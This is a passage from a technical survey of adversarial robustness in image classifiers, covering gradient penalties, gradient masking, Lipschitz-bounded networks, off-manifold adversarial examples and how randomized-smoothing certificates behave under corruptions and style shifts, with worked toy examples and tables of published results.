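A one-dimensional example shows how little the penalty can constrain beyond the data. Suppose there are two training examples, x = −1 with the label −1 and x = +1 with the label +1, and the sign of a score s(x) determines the label. Consider

s(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³.

This score equals −1 at x = −1 and +1 at x = +1, so the squared error is zero. Its slope, 1.5 − 1.5x², is also zero at both training points. The loss and the penalty are therefore at their minimum for any λ. To the right of x = +1, the score behaves as follows:

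| x | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score s(x) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0 | −1 | −9 |
| Slope | 0 | −0.32 | −1.88 | −3 | −4.5 | −12 |

The score hardly changes at first, then changes sign at √3 and reaches −9 at x = 3. If larger values of x are stronger evidence for the label +1, the classifier has reversed the pattern in the data. With the score as a logit, the classifier has 99.99% confidence in −1 at x = 3, compared with 73% confidence in the correct label at each training point.

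The straight line s(x) = x fits the data equally well and never reverses. But its slope is 1 everywhere, so a penalty on the gradient of the score favours the cubic. A penalty on the gradient of the squared error is zero for both functions, because that gradient is a multiple of the error and both functions fit the data exactly. A larger λ does not help in either case.

Training with strong noise would favour the line over the cubic. Around each training point, noise of standard deviation σ gives the line a mean squared error of σ² and the cubic one of 6.75σ⁴ + 3.75σ⁶. At σ = 0.1, the cubic has the lower error, 0.0007 against 0.01, which agrees with Bishop's equivalence for small noise. At σ = 1, the cubic's error is 10.5 against the line's 1, because many noisy copies land where the cubic bends away from the right answer. Like the gradient penalty, noise training does not constrain the function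 at inputs beyond the reach of its noisy copies.

The penalty does not rule out a function like this cubic, though a real network may never learn one, because its architecture and training method also influence what it learns.

### Gradient masking

For cross-entropy with two labels, the loss gradient has length (1 − p)‖∇z‖, where p is the confidence in the correct label and z is the score. Training can shrink this gradient by making z less sensitive to the input, as intended. It can also push p towards 1, where softmax saturates and changes to z barely affect the loss. Saturation can cause gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist.

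Multiplying all the weights of the toy classifier by 50 leaves every label the same, and the nearest "dog" image is still only 0.2 away from the cat image. But the cat score rises to 40, so the confidence in "cat" differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. In single-precision arithmetic, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 and the loss gradient to exactly 0. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, although the attack from the first example, which moves each pixel by 0.15, still works.

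Ross and Doshi-Velez found this effect in defensive distillation, an earlier defence that trains a network on another network's softened confidences. The defence divides the logits by a constant (50 in their experiments) during training but not afterwards. On two of three datasets, one-step gradient attacks on distilled networks usually left the images unchanged. However, changes computed on a different network did fool the distilled networks.

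Gradient-free attacks test for gradient masking because they use only the classifier's labels or confidences. The boundary attack, for example, starts from an image that has the wrong label and moves it towards the original image in random steps, keeping the label wrong. If it gets closer to the original than projected gradient descent does, the gradients were misleading. A transfer attack, which computes its changes on another network, tests for masking in a similar way.

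Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images per dataset with projected gradient descent, the boundary attack and two other methods that can get around masking. For each image, they counted the closest adversarial example that any attack found. Projected gradient descent found it for most images, but the other attacks found it for a significant share, so using projected gradient descent alone would have overstated the robustness. The penalised networks still kept much of their accuracy against all four attacks combined.

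| CIFAR-10 training | Accuracy without attack | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

This is good evidence that the penalty produces real robustness to small changes, but weaker evidence for their claim that it is competitive with adversarial training. They put the gap at about five percentage points, but at 8/255 the network trained against attacks of that size was almost 13 points ahead, though it was less accurate without attack. On ImageNet, the penalised network's top five predictions included the correct label for 47% of images at 2/255 and only 4% at 8/255.

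### ImageNet robustness from unaltered photographs

A later study came much closer to adversarial training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, an image network, on ImageNet with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient and no attacked images. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of several gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free attack, allowing changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value.

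| Network and training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer, standard training | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Swin Transformer, gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Swin Transformer, adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU, gradient penalty | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU, gradient penalty | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU, adversarial training | 59.5% | 31.6% |
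| ResNet-50 with GeLU, adversarial training | 59.3% | 32.6% |

The penalised transformer reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the one adversarially trained with a state-of-the-art recipe, and each of its training steps took 63% as long.

The penalty's success depended on the activation function. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smooth alternative, in a ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty but by only one point under adversarial training. To reduce the penalty, training has to differentiate the input gradient, which jumps between linear pieces in a ReLU network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to work with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman did obtain some robustness with ReLU networks, possibly because their finite step can cross from one piece to the next.

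Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also checked for masking. Doubling the number of iterations for all but the gradient-free attack increased the success rate by 0.02 points, and adding further attacks increased it by 0.08. The penalised network kept 63.6% accuracy against changes computed on the adversarially trained network, but 54% when the same attack used its own gradients. As the allowed change grew, accuracy fell smoothly to zero. Masking would usually produce the opposite results, such as transferred attacks that work better than direct ones.

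The remaining gap to adversarial training widens with distance from the data, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. On the original photographs, the two networks had the same average gradient length in ℓ2, 0.31, compared with 28.7 after standard training. Along the path towards an attacked image, the gradient grew faster in the penalised network, and its curvature rose sharply soon after the path left the photograph. This is consistent with the local bound, since the penalty is applied at the photographs, while adversarial training also trains the network on points around them.

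A small gradient was also a poor sign that the penalised network's label was correct. That network had small gradients on many of the photographs it misclassified, whereas the adversarially trained network had mostly large gradients on its errors.

There appears to be no published replication of the ImageNet result from 2025 or 2026, and no published attack that breaks it. The closest recent work is *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026), which replaces the input gradient with sensitive directions derived from the network's weights and activations. On handwritten digits, the method matched adversarial training with 40 attack steps for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm but, as one would expect from a local method, fell behind for larger ones. It does not certify robustness.

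The standard penalty also leaves the overall size of the logits unconstrained, although this size can serve as a rough measure of how typical an input is. Adding the same quantity to every logit does not change the softmax confidences, the loss or its gradient, even if that quantity varies greatly from input to input. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits as the measure and penalises its gradient instead. This penalty, too, acts only at the training inputs.

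### Bounding the Lipschitz constant by construction

Some networks are designed to have a known Lipschitz constant, so the constraint holds at every input, including those unlike the training data. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of such designs in *Lipschitz Thinking*. They start from the fact that the Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, which then has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

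A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is the largest factor by which that matrix can lengthen a vector. Designers can limit this factor in three ways:

- add a penalty that pulls each matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves all lengths, although in practice this achieves the limit only approximately;
- compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters by a formula that always respects the limit, such as dividing a matrix by its largest lengthening factor;
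- start with orthogonal matrices and use training steps that keep them orthogonal.

The certificate then takes a single pass. If a change of length r moves the vector of scores by at most Lr, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 · Lr. The label is therefore constant within the ℓ2 distance

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

This involves no sampling and no chance of a false certificate, unlike randomized smoothing. Brau and colleagues stress that it proves the label is stable, not that it is correct, and the same is true of a smoothing certificate.

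In the one-dimensional example, a score with Lipschitz constant 1 that fits both training points must be a straight line between them. To the right of x = 1, it can fall by at most 1 per unit, so it cannot change sign before x = 2 or drop below −1 at x = 3. The cubic changed sign at x = 1.73 and reached −9 at x = 3. A network with this bound can still reverse the pattern beyond x = 2, but only gradually.

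This control lowers accuracy. Johnson and Rim note that multiplying the layers' constants usually overstates the constant of the whole network, because the directions one layer stretches most are rarely those the next layer stretches most. Limiting every layer therefore restricts the network more than robustness requires. Orthogonal layers reduce this overestimate, and *LipNeXt* uses them to scale such networks to two billion parameters. It reports the following results.

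| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, radius 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from one network with 512 million parameters, trained partly on artificially generated images. A 2021 design trained without those images reached 74.6% accuracy without attack and 32.1% at the larger radius. The ImageNet figures come from two networks, each trained for its own radius, and training for the larger radius lowered accuracy without attack by 16 points. At a radius of 1.0, the best smoothing method in the earlier table certified 64% of its test images.

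The certified radii are also far smaller than the image changes in the gradient-penalty experiments. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 moves it 6.1 units in ℓ2, which is 43 times the smaller ImageNet radius. The penalised transformer kept 51.6% accuracy against attacks of up to that length, but there is no proof that it would do as well against a better attack.

Lipschitz-bounded designs do not extend easily to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their central operation, attention, computes a weighted average of its inputs, with weights that depend on products of those inputs. Its rate of change grows without limit as the inputs grow, so standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional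 image networks.

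## Small steps off the data manifold

Training data determine a classifier's labels on the data manifold but hardly constrain them in the space next to it. The off-manifold hypothesis holds that most adversarial examples lie in this space, a short step from real images. A gradient penalty may help there because it penalises the classifier's sensitivity to small changes to the training images in every direction, including those that lead off the manifold.

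### The dimpled manifold model

A classifier with two labels has a decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted label changes. For images with n pixel values, the boundary usually has n − 1 dimensions. Training and testing check it only where it meets the data manifold, which has far fewer than n dimensions.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training places the decision boundary very close to the data manifold. If the manifold is a horizontal sheet with photographs of cats and guacamole scattered across it, the boundary is more like a second sheet lying almost on top of the first than a vertical wall between the two groups. In their model, misclassified examples pull the boundary towards the manifold early in training, until the two nearly coincide. Later, the boundary develops shallow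 dimples, so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole.

Shallow dimples are enough if the classifier's confidence changes steeply in the vertical direction. An attacker can then change an image's label from "cat" to "guacamole" by moving the image slightly downwards. The change looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the direction in which real photographs of guacamole lie.

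The model also accounts for an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues ran in 2019. They altered training images until a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on only the altered images and their wrong labels. The new network still labelled many ordinary test images correctly. In the dimpled model, the original boundary passes a distance ε below a cat image, and the attack moves the image down by 2ε. The new network must learn to label the moved image "guacamole", so its boundary passes ε above that image, exactly where the old boundary was. Ilyas and colleagues instead proposed that images contain predictive patterns that people do not notice, and Shamir and colleagues consider the two explanations compatible.

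At least in principle, two networks can fit the data equally well and differ greatly in robustness. In *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, Sutton, Tyukin and colleagues (2024) prove that, for certain data distributions, such pairs exist within the same architecture. Both networks label every training and test example correctly and minimise the loss, but tiny changes to the examples flip the labels of nearly half of them in one network and of none in the other. The weights of the two networks can be arbitrarily close. The theorem does not predict which network training would find.

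### How much is explained by counting directions

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and reconstructs it from them. Varying each of these numbers slightly gives k directions along the manifold. They ran projected gradient descent, confining its steps to directions either along or off the manifold. The table compares the distances of the resulting adversarial examples with those from an unrestricted attack. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

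| Dataset | n | k | Distance, on-manifold attack | Distance, off-manifold attack | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 times | 1.03 times | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 times | 1.01 times | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 times | 1.02 times | 6.5 |

Restricting an attack to off-manifold directions barely lengthens it, while restricting it to on-manifold directions makes it several times longer. But the last column shows that this is largely because off-manifold directions far outnumber on-manifold ones. If a classifier were equally sensitive to every direction, the part of its gradient along the manifold would be √(k/n) times the length of the whole gradient, and an on-manifold attack would have to be √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted one. Only the CIFAR-10 network exceeded this figure. The results therefore support the claim that attacks mostly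 leave the manifold, but give little support to the claim that training makes networks especially steep in each off-manifold direction.

### Errors on the manifold

Adversarial examples can also lie exactly on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a small ReLU network made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues then ran projected gradient descent on the inner sphere, returning to its surface after every step. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the sphere was 1.25 apart.

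They also proved that rare errors must be close to most points on such a sphere. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a small error region centred on one pole has to extend nearly to the equator. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the gap between the region and the equator is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million.

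This example shows that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold, but it is unusual. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so there is only one direction off the manifold at each point, whereas photographs seem to have thousands. Gilmer and colleagues also found that the geometry of real data is less restrictive. On MNIST, they constructed a set containing 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59, while the nearest errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were 1.3 away on average.

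In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked image classifiers by changing the short code that a generative model turns into an image, so the altered image should stay near the manifold. The table shows how much accuracy CIFAR-10 networks kept.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack, up to 8/255 | Attack on the code |
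|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial, pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial, attacks on the code | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial, both attacks | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Training against either attack alone gave little protection against the other. However, the table does not show that on-manifold attacks are stronger at equal size, because a small change in the code can alter many pixels considerably.

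Xiao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the directions in which the training images vary most and least as rough stand-ins for directions along and off the manifold. With the same limit on ℓ2 length, a standard CIFAR-10 network had 12% accuracy under an attack confined to the 500 directions of greatest variation, 22% under one confined to the 500 directions of least variation, and 5% under an unrestricted attack.

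These figures seem to contradict those of Shamir and colleagues, but Xiao and colleagues gave both attacks 500 directions, whereas Shamir and colleagues compared 128 directions along the manifold with 2,944 off it. A typical direction along the manifold may be at least as dangerous as one off it. An attacker who can combine directions freely still gains most from the off-manifold ones, because there are so many of them.

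With enough data, on-manifold errors also become rarer, but a network can remain vulnerable to small steps off the manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) describes a network trained to decide whether a curve in a 60-by-60 image crosses itself. A program drew each curve from a list of parameters, so the manifold was known exactly and the correct label could be recomputed after every change. With 66 million training images, the network reached 98.75% accuracy. The most effective attack on the parameters, which kept the images on the manifold, lowered this to 94.8%, and the curves the network got wrong tended to be hard for people too. An attack on the pixels, which moved the images off the manifold, lowered accuracy to 12.9% with changes of ℓ2 length 0.15, which are very hard to see.

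The regions that attackers use also appear to be large. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the closest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and random mixtures of these directions usually met the boundary at similar distances. Adversarial training moved the boundary away and made it flatter. These measurements are consistent with a boundary that runs alongside the data, although Paiton and colleagues did not separate directions along the manifold from those off it.

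*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a related explanation based on the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. This set has a far higher dimension than the corresponding human concept, so it comes close to almost any input. Across 18 networks, the ones with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. This correlation doesn't establish whether reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

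### A definition of off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues measure how a classifier's sensitivity divides between the two kinds of direction. Let f(x) be its output for one class at an image x on the manifold, and let u be random Gaussian noise. Write u_off for the part of u at right angles to the manifold. The classifier has relative off-manifold robustness ρ if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ,

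where E is the average over the noise. A small ρ means that the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the total change in the output.

For vanishingly small noise, this ratio equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. Over a very short distance, the output changes by ∇f · u. If each component of u has variance σ², the average of (∇f · u)² is σ²‖∇f‖². Keeping only the off-manifold noise gives σ²‖∇_off f‖², where ∇_off f is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The ratio is therefore

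‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖².

So a classifier is robust off the manifold, in this relative sense, exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. For larger noise, this equivalence holds only under further assumptions, including limits on how sharply the manifold curves.

Such gradients often look like recognisable parts of the object, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise. Srinivas and colleagues explain this using the ideal (Bayes-optimal) classifier. This classifier is undefined off the manifold, so they spread the data distribution slightly into the surrounding space. The gradient of the classifier's log-probability then combines the gradients of the classes' log-densities, and they take these gradients to lie along the manifold. Any component unrelated to the label, such as an irrelevant background, cancels out.

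### Why an even-handed penalty flattens off-manifold directions first

A gradient penalty gives equal weight to the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the squared gradient norm. Shrinking the on-manifold part eventually conflicts with fitting the labels, because the output has to change along the manifold to tell classes apart. Shrinking the off-manifold part does not conflict with fitting the labels, because the data contain no examples off the manifold.

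A linear score with two inputs shows the effect. Take s = ax₁ + bx₂, with one training example at (−1, 0) whose target is −1 and one at (1, 0) whose target is 1. All the data lie on the x₁ axis, so b is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The objective is

(a − 1)² + λ(a² + b²).

Without the penalty, b doesn't affect the loss, so it keeps its starting value. With the penalty, a settles at 1/(1 + λ), while b decays towards zero at a rate proportional to λ. The results below assume that b starts at 1 and training lasts for 50 units of time (the number of steps times the step size).

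| λ | a, along the manifold | b, off the manifold | Off-manifold share of squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0% |

A moderate gradient penalty removes the off-manifold sensitivity and keeps most of the useful slope, but a strong one flattens that slope too. In a linear model, setting the off-manifold weight to zero (b = 0) protects against off-manifold steps of any length. In a neural network, a zero off-manifold gradient at one input doesn't guarantee this protection, because the gradient varies between inputs.

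### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues looked for this pattern in ResNet18 networks, which are small image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10. They used four methods at many strengths:

- a gradient penalty;
- training on noisy images, which they call randomized smoothing, although the training objective involves no majority vote;
- a smoothness penalty on the squared difference between the outputs for an image and a noisy copy of it;
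- adversarial training.

Srinivas and colleagues used an autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers to estimate 128 manifold directions at each image. They then moved images by a fixed ℓ2 length in random directions along or off this estimated manifold, and measured how much the network's vector of class probabilities changed. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

As the strength of the robust training increased, the networks passed through three regimes:

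| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than on-manifold, but falling | Roughly constant | High |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on-manifold | Still roughly constant | Still high |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply |

The pattern was similar across training methods, which suggests that it comes from the conflict between stability and fitting the labels rather than from a detail of one penalty. The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier. Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model's gradients as a substitute for the unknown optimal gradients, and networks in this regime had the gradients most similar to them.

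The point where on-manifold sensitivity starts to fall is a useful guide to how strong a penalty should be. Beyond it, a higher stability score may mean that the network is becoming less sensitive to differences between classes. Srinivas and colleagues therefore suggest that robustness benchmarks should separate on-manifold from off-manifold sensitivity, and that a model should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

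Their measurements do not establish adversarial robustness, because the perturbations were random. Suppose the off-manifold part of a gradient is twice as long as the on-manifold part, but spread over 2,944 directions instead of 128. A random off-manifold step then changes the output by only about 0.4 times as much as a random on-manifold step of the same length. But an attacker who chooses the best off-manifold direction can still change the output twice as much as one who chooses the best on-manifold direction. A network can therefore look Bayes-aligned in this test even though the perturbations that change its output most are off the manifold.

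The perturbations were also small and started from real images, so the results do not extend to inputs far from all data. The directions are estimates, since nobody knows the true manifold of photographs. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously prove that robust training produces off-manifold robustness in neural networks. They explain the trend with an argument about competing objectives, and their result for linear models is exact, but the evidence for real networks is experimental.

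### Stable under noise, unstable under attack

The gap between random and chosen perturbations can be enormous. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an input at a distance ε from a flat decision boundary in n dimensions. If a perturbation comes uniformly from a ball of radius δ, with δ at least ε, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

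½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With δ = 2ε, the bound is 28% in four dimensions and below 10⁻¹⁹¹ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker moves straight towards the boundary, whereas a random perturbation is spread over all n dimensions, so typically only about 1/√n of its length lies in that direction.

Sutton and colleagues observed the same gap in trained networks. They trained a separate network on each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of the test images. For each vulnerable image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations. When these were up to twice as long as the attack, at least one changed the label for only 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 was vulnerable on 94% of the images, but random perturbations up to ten times as long as the attack changed the label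 for only 2.5% of those.

At the largest size, the flat-boundary formula predicts that 2,000 random draws will succeed on at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but they succeeded on 41%. Either the boundary bends towards the images, or the gradient attack often missed the nearest adversarial example. Either way, random testing still misses most of the vulnerability at sizes close to the attack's.

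Sutton and colleagues also found that training with large random noise hardly reduced vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and substantially lowered accuracy. Kindermans and Staats had more success on their images of curves, where noise cut adversarial errors by about 90%. Line drawings remain legible under strong noise, and the curve training set was more than a thousand times as large as CIFAR-10, so the difference in results may reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

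### Why the smoothing certificate survives this objection

Sutton and colleagues extend their criticism to certification with random noise, arguing that it may need exponentially many samples to find a single misclassified copy. However, the theorem behind randomized smoothing depends only on the vote share, and the number of samples needed to estimate a given share does not depend on the dimension. The criticism would be serious for a method that searched for rare errors near the input.

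If a flat boundary lies 0.1 away from a CIFAR-10 image, a random perturbation from a ball of radius 0.5 crosses it with a probability below 10⁻²⁷. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 adds much longer noise vectors, so about 42% of the noisy copies cross the boundary. The remaining 58% give a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.58), or about 0.1, before the correction for sampling error. Smoothing can therefore detect a nearby boundary that the shorter perturbations almost never cross.

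The certificate also does not overstate robustness when the noise is weak. Noise with a typical length of 0.5 in this space has σ = 0.009. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only 0.034, well short of the boundary. The formula converts stability under random noise into a guarantee against an attacker, which covers a much shorter distance.

This guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose the base classifier assigns a wrong label in a flat band 0.001 wide that begins 0.01 from an image, and the right label everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, only about 0.08% of the noisy copies land in the band, so 100,000 copies give a certified radius of about 1.5. But a step of just over 0.01 into the band still makes the base classifier mislabel the image. If an operator computes the certificate from noisy copies but returns the base classifier's label,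 perhaps to save time on later requests, the guarantee doesn't cover that label.

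## How smoothing certificates hold up when the data change

Fog, a new camera or a different hospital can change an image far more than the attacks in the previous section do, although nobody chooses these changes to cause errors. Brightening every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it 5.5 units in ℓ2. Certified radii at σ = 0.5 are usually around 1, so the original image's certificate doesn't cover the brighter one, and the smoothed classifier has to take a new vote over noisy copies of it.

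### Corrupted photographs

Sun, Mehra and colleagues, in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, measured the effect of common corruptions on three kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained one kind with Gaussian noise, one with SmoothAdv and one with MACER. SmoothAdv, introduced by Salman and colleagues, trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier. MACER adds a term to the training loss that favours larger certified radii.

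The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Sun and colleagues sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency, which is high for fine grain and low for gradual changes across the image:

- high frequency: three kinds of random noise, pixelation and JPEG compression;
- medium frequency: four kinds of blur, and elastic distortion;
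- low frequency: fog, frost, snow, and changes of brightness and contrast.

On clean images, SmoothAdv and MACER had a higher average certified radius (ACR) than plain noise training, but all three methods did much worse on low-frequency corruptions than on high-frequency ones. The ACR fell by up to 54% from clean images to the most severe corruptions. Sun and colleagues also give a range of 35% to 75% for low-frequency corruptions, which probably describes individual corruptions rather than the group average. They found a similar weakness in classifiers certified by interval bound propagation, a deterministic method that tracks the range of possible values through each layer of a network.

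### Wrong labels and weaker votes

The ACR equals the accuracy multiplied by the mean radius of the correct predictions, so it can fall because the classifier gets more labels wrong or because its correct predictions receive a smaller share of the votes. For example, an accuracy of 64% and a mean radius of 0.80 give an ACR of 0.51. Halving either one, to 32% or to 0.40, halves the ACR. At σ = 0.5, a single image's radius falls from 0.80 to 0.40 when the share of votes for its label falls from 95% to 79%.

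An operator can detect weaker votes because the radius shrinks or the classifier abstains, but needs the true labels to detect wrong ones. Sun and colleagues measured the average certified radius (ACR) but not ordinary accuracy, so the 54% figure doesn't show how much of the loss comes from weaker votes and how much from wrong labels.

They argue that the loss is a shortcoming of the certified methods, because networks trained for robustness without certificates remained accurate on all three groups of corruptions. That accuracy shows that the corrupted images are still recognisable, but the comparison is between the accuracy of one kind of model and the certified radius of another. The smoothed classifier also has a harder task, since it must recognise the corrupted images with strong noise added.

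Some of the lost radius may be unavoidable. Halving the contrast of the toy cat image (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) gives (0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45). The label is still "cat", but the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the certified radius from 0.2 to 0.1. The smaller radius is accurate, because the nearest "dog" image is half as far away. Lower contrast brings all images closer together, which reduces the largest radius any classifier can certify while still telling them apart. A uniform change of brightness doesn't have this effect unless pixel values reach the end of their range.

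### Why low frequencies do more damage

To check that the result did not depend on the choice of corruptions, Sun and colleagues added wave patterns to the test images. Each pattern had a single spatial frequency and an ℓ2 norm of 4 in each colour channel. The ACR was below 0.3 at low and medium frequencies for all three training methods, and much higher at high frequencies.

Their explanation starts from the fact that natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies. Training noise therefore changes the high frequencies most, relative to the image's own content.

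The noise probably hides fine detail during training, so the network learns to ignore that detail and rely on the broad shapes and shading that remain visible. A strong high-frequency wave then does little harm, but fog or frost changes the features the network relies on. Familiarity with such waves alone does not explain this pattern. At σ = 0.5, the noise's component along any one wave has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a wave with an L2 norm of 4 is eight standard deviations out at every frequency.

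### Training on a wider range of frequencies

FourierMix, the remedy that Sun and colleagues propose, changes training images at all frequencies in similar proportion. It works as follows:

1. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position).
2. FourierMix multiplies each amplitude by a random factor close to 1, so strong and weak waves change by similar percentages.
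3. It shifts each phase by a random amount. It limits these shifts because phase carries most of what makes an image recognisable.
4. It transforms the result back into an image and mixes it with randomly rotated, stretched or shifted versions.

An additional term in the training loss favours consistent predictions between noisy copies of the same image, to handle the Gaussian noise used in the vote. It also favours consistent predictions between the original image and its altered versions, to handle changes in the data.

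Classifiers trained with FourierMix had consistently and significantly higher certified robustness on several corruption benchmarks than those trained with earlier augmentation methods, and they were less sensitive to waves of all frequencies. Sun and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods depended on the benchmark, because popular benchmarks favour certain frequencies. They therefore built a new benchmark that covers the spectrum more evenly, with separate test sets for different frequency ranges. However, it tests the same property that FourierMix was designed to improve. A photograph from a new viewpoint, or a drawing, can differ from the training data in ways that frequency does not describe.

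### Unseen styles and unseen hospitals

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about new domains in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained smoothed classifiers on three of the styles and certified them on the fourth. The average certified radius against pixel changes was only about 6% lower in the unseen style.

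They attribute this to a tolerance for noise that carries over between styles. At a noise strength of 0.5, a network trained without noise correctly labelled 24% of noisy images in the familiar styles and 21% in the unseen one. A network trained with noise correctly labelled 86% and 69%.

The 6% figure probably leaves out most of the damage from wrong labels, because Alhamoud and colleagues describe their average as covering correctly classified images. If they left errors out instead of counting them as zero, the figure measures only how much the votes weakened. Accuracy on noisy images also fell by a fifth, from 86% to 69%. Together, the two losses would lower the ACR, as Sun and colleagues define it, by roughly a quarter.

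The experiments also differ in ways that favour PACS:

- Sun and colleagues trained on a single set of clean photographs, while the PACS classifiers learned from three styles at once.
- Alhamoud and colleagues follow a benchmark whose networks start from weights learned on ImageNet, so even the "unseen" photographs resemble images that the networks had already learned from.
- Cartoons and sketches usually have strong outlines and high contrast, which noise obscures less than it obscures a foggy photograph.

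The results are therefore consistent with each other, and they suggest that certificates hold up better under a change of style when training was varied and the new images still stand out from the noise.

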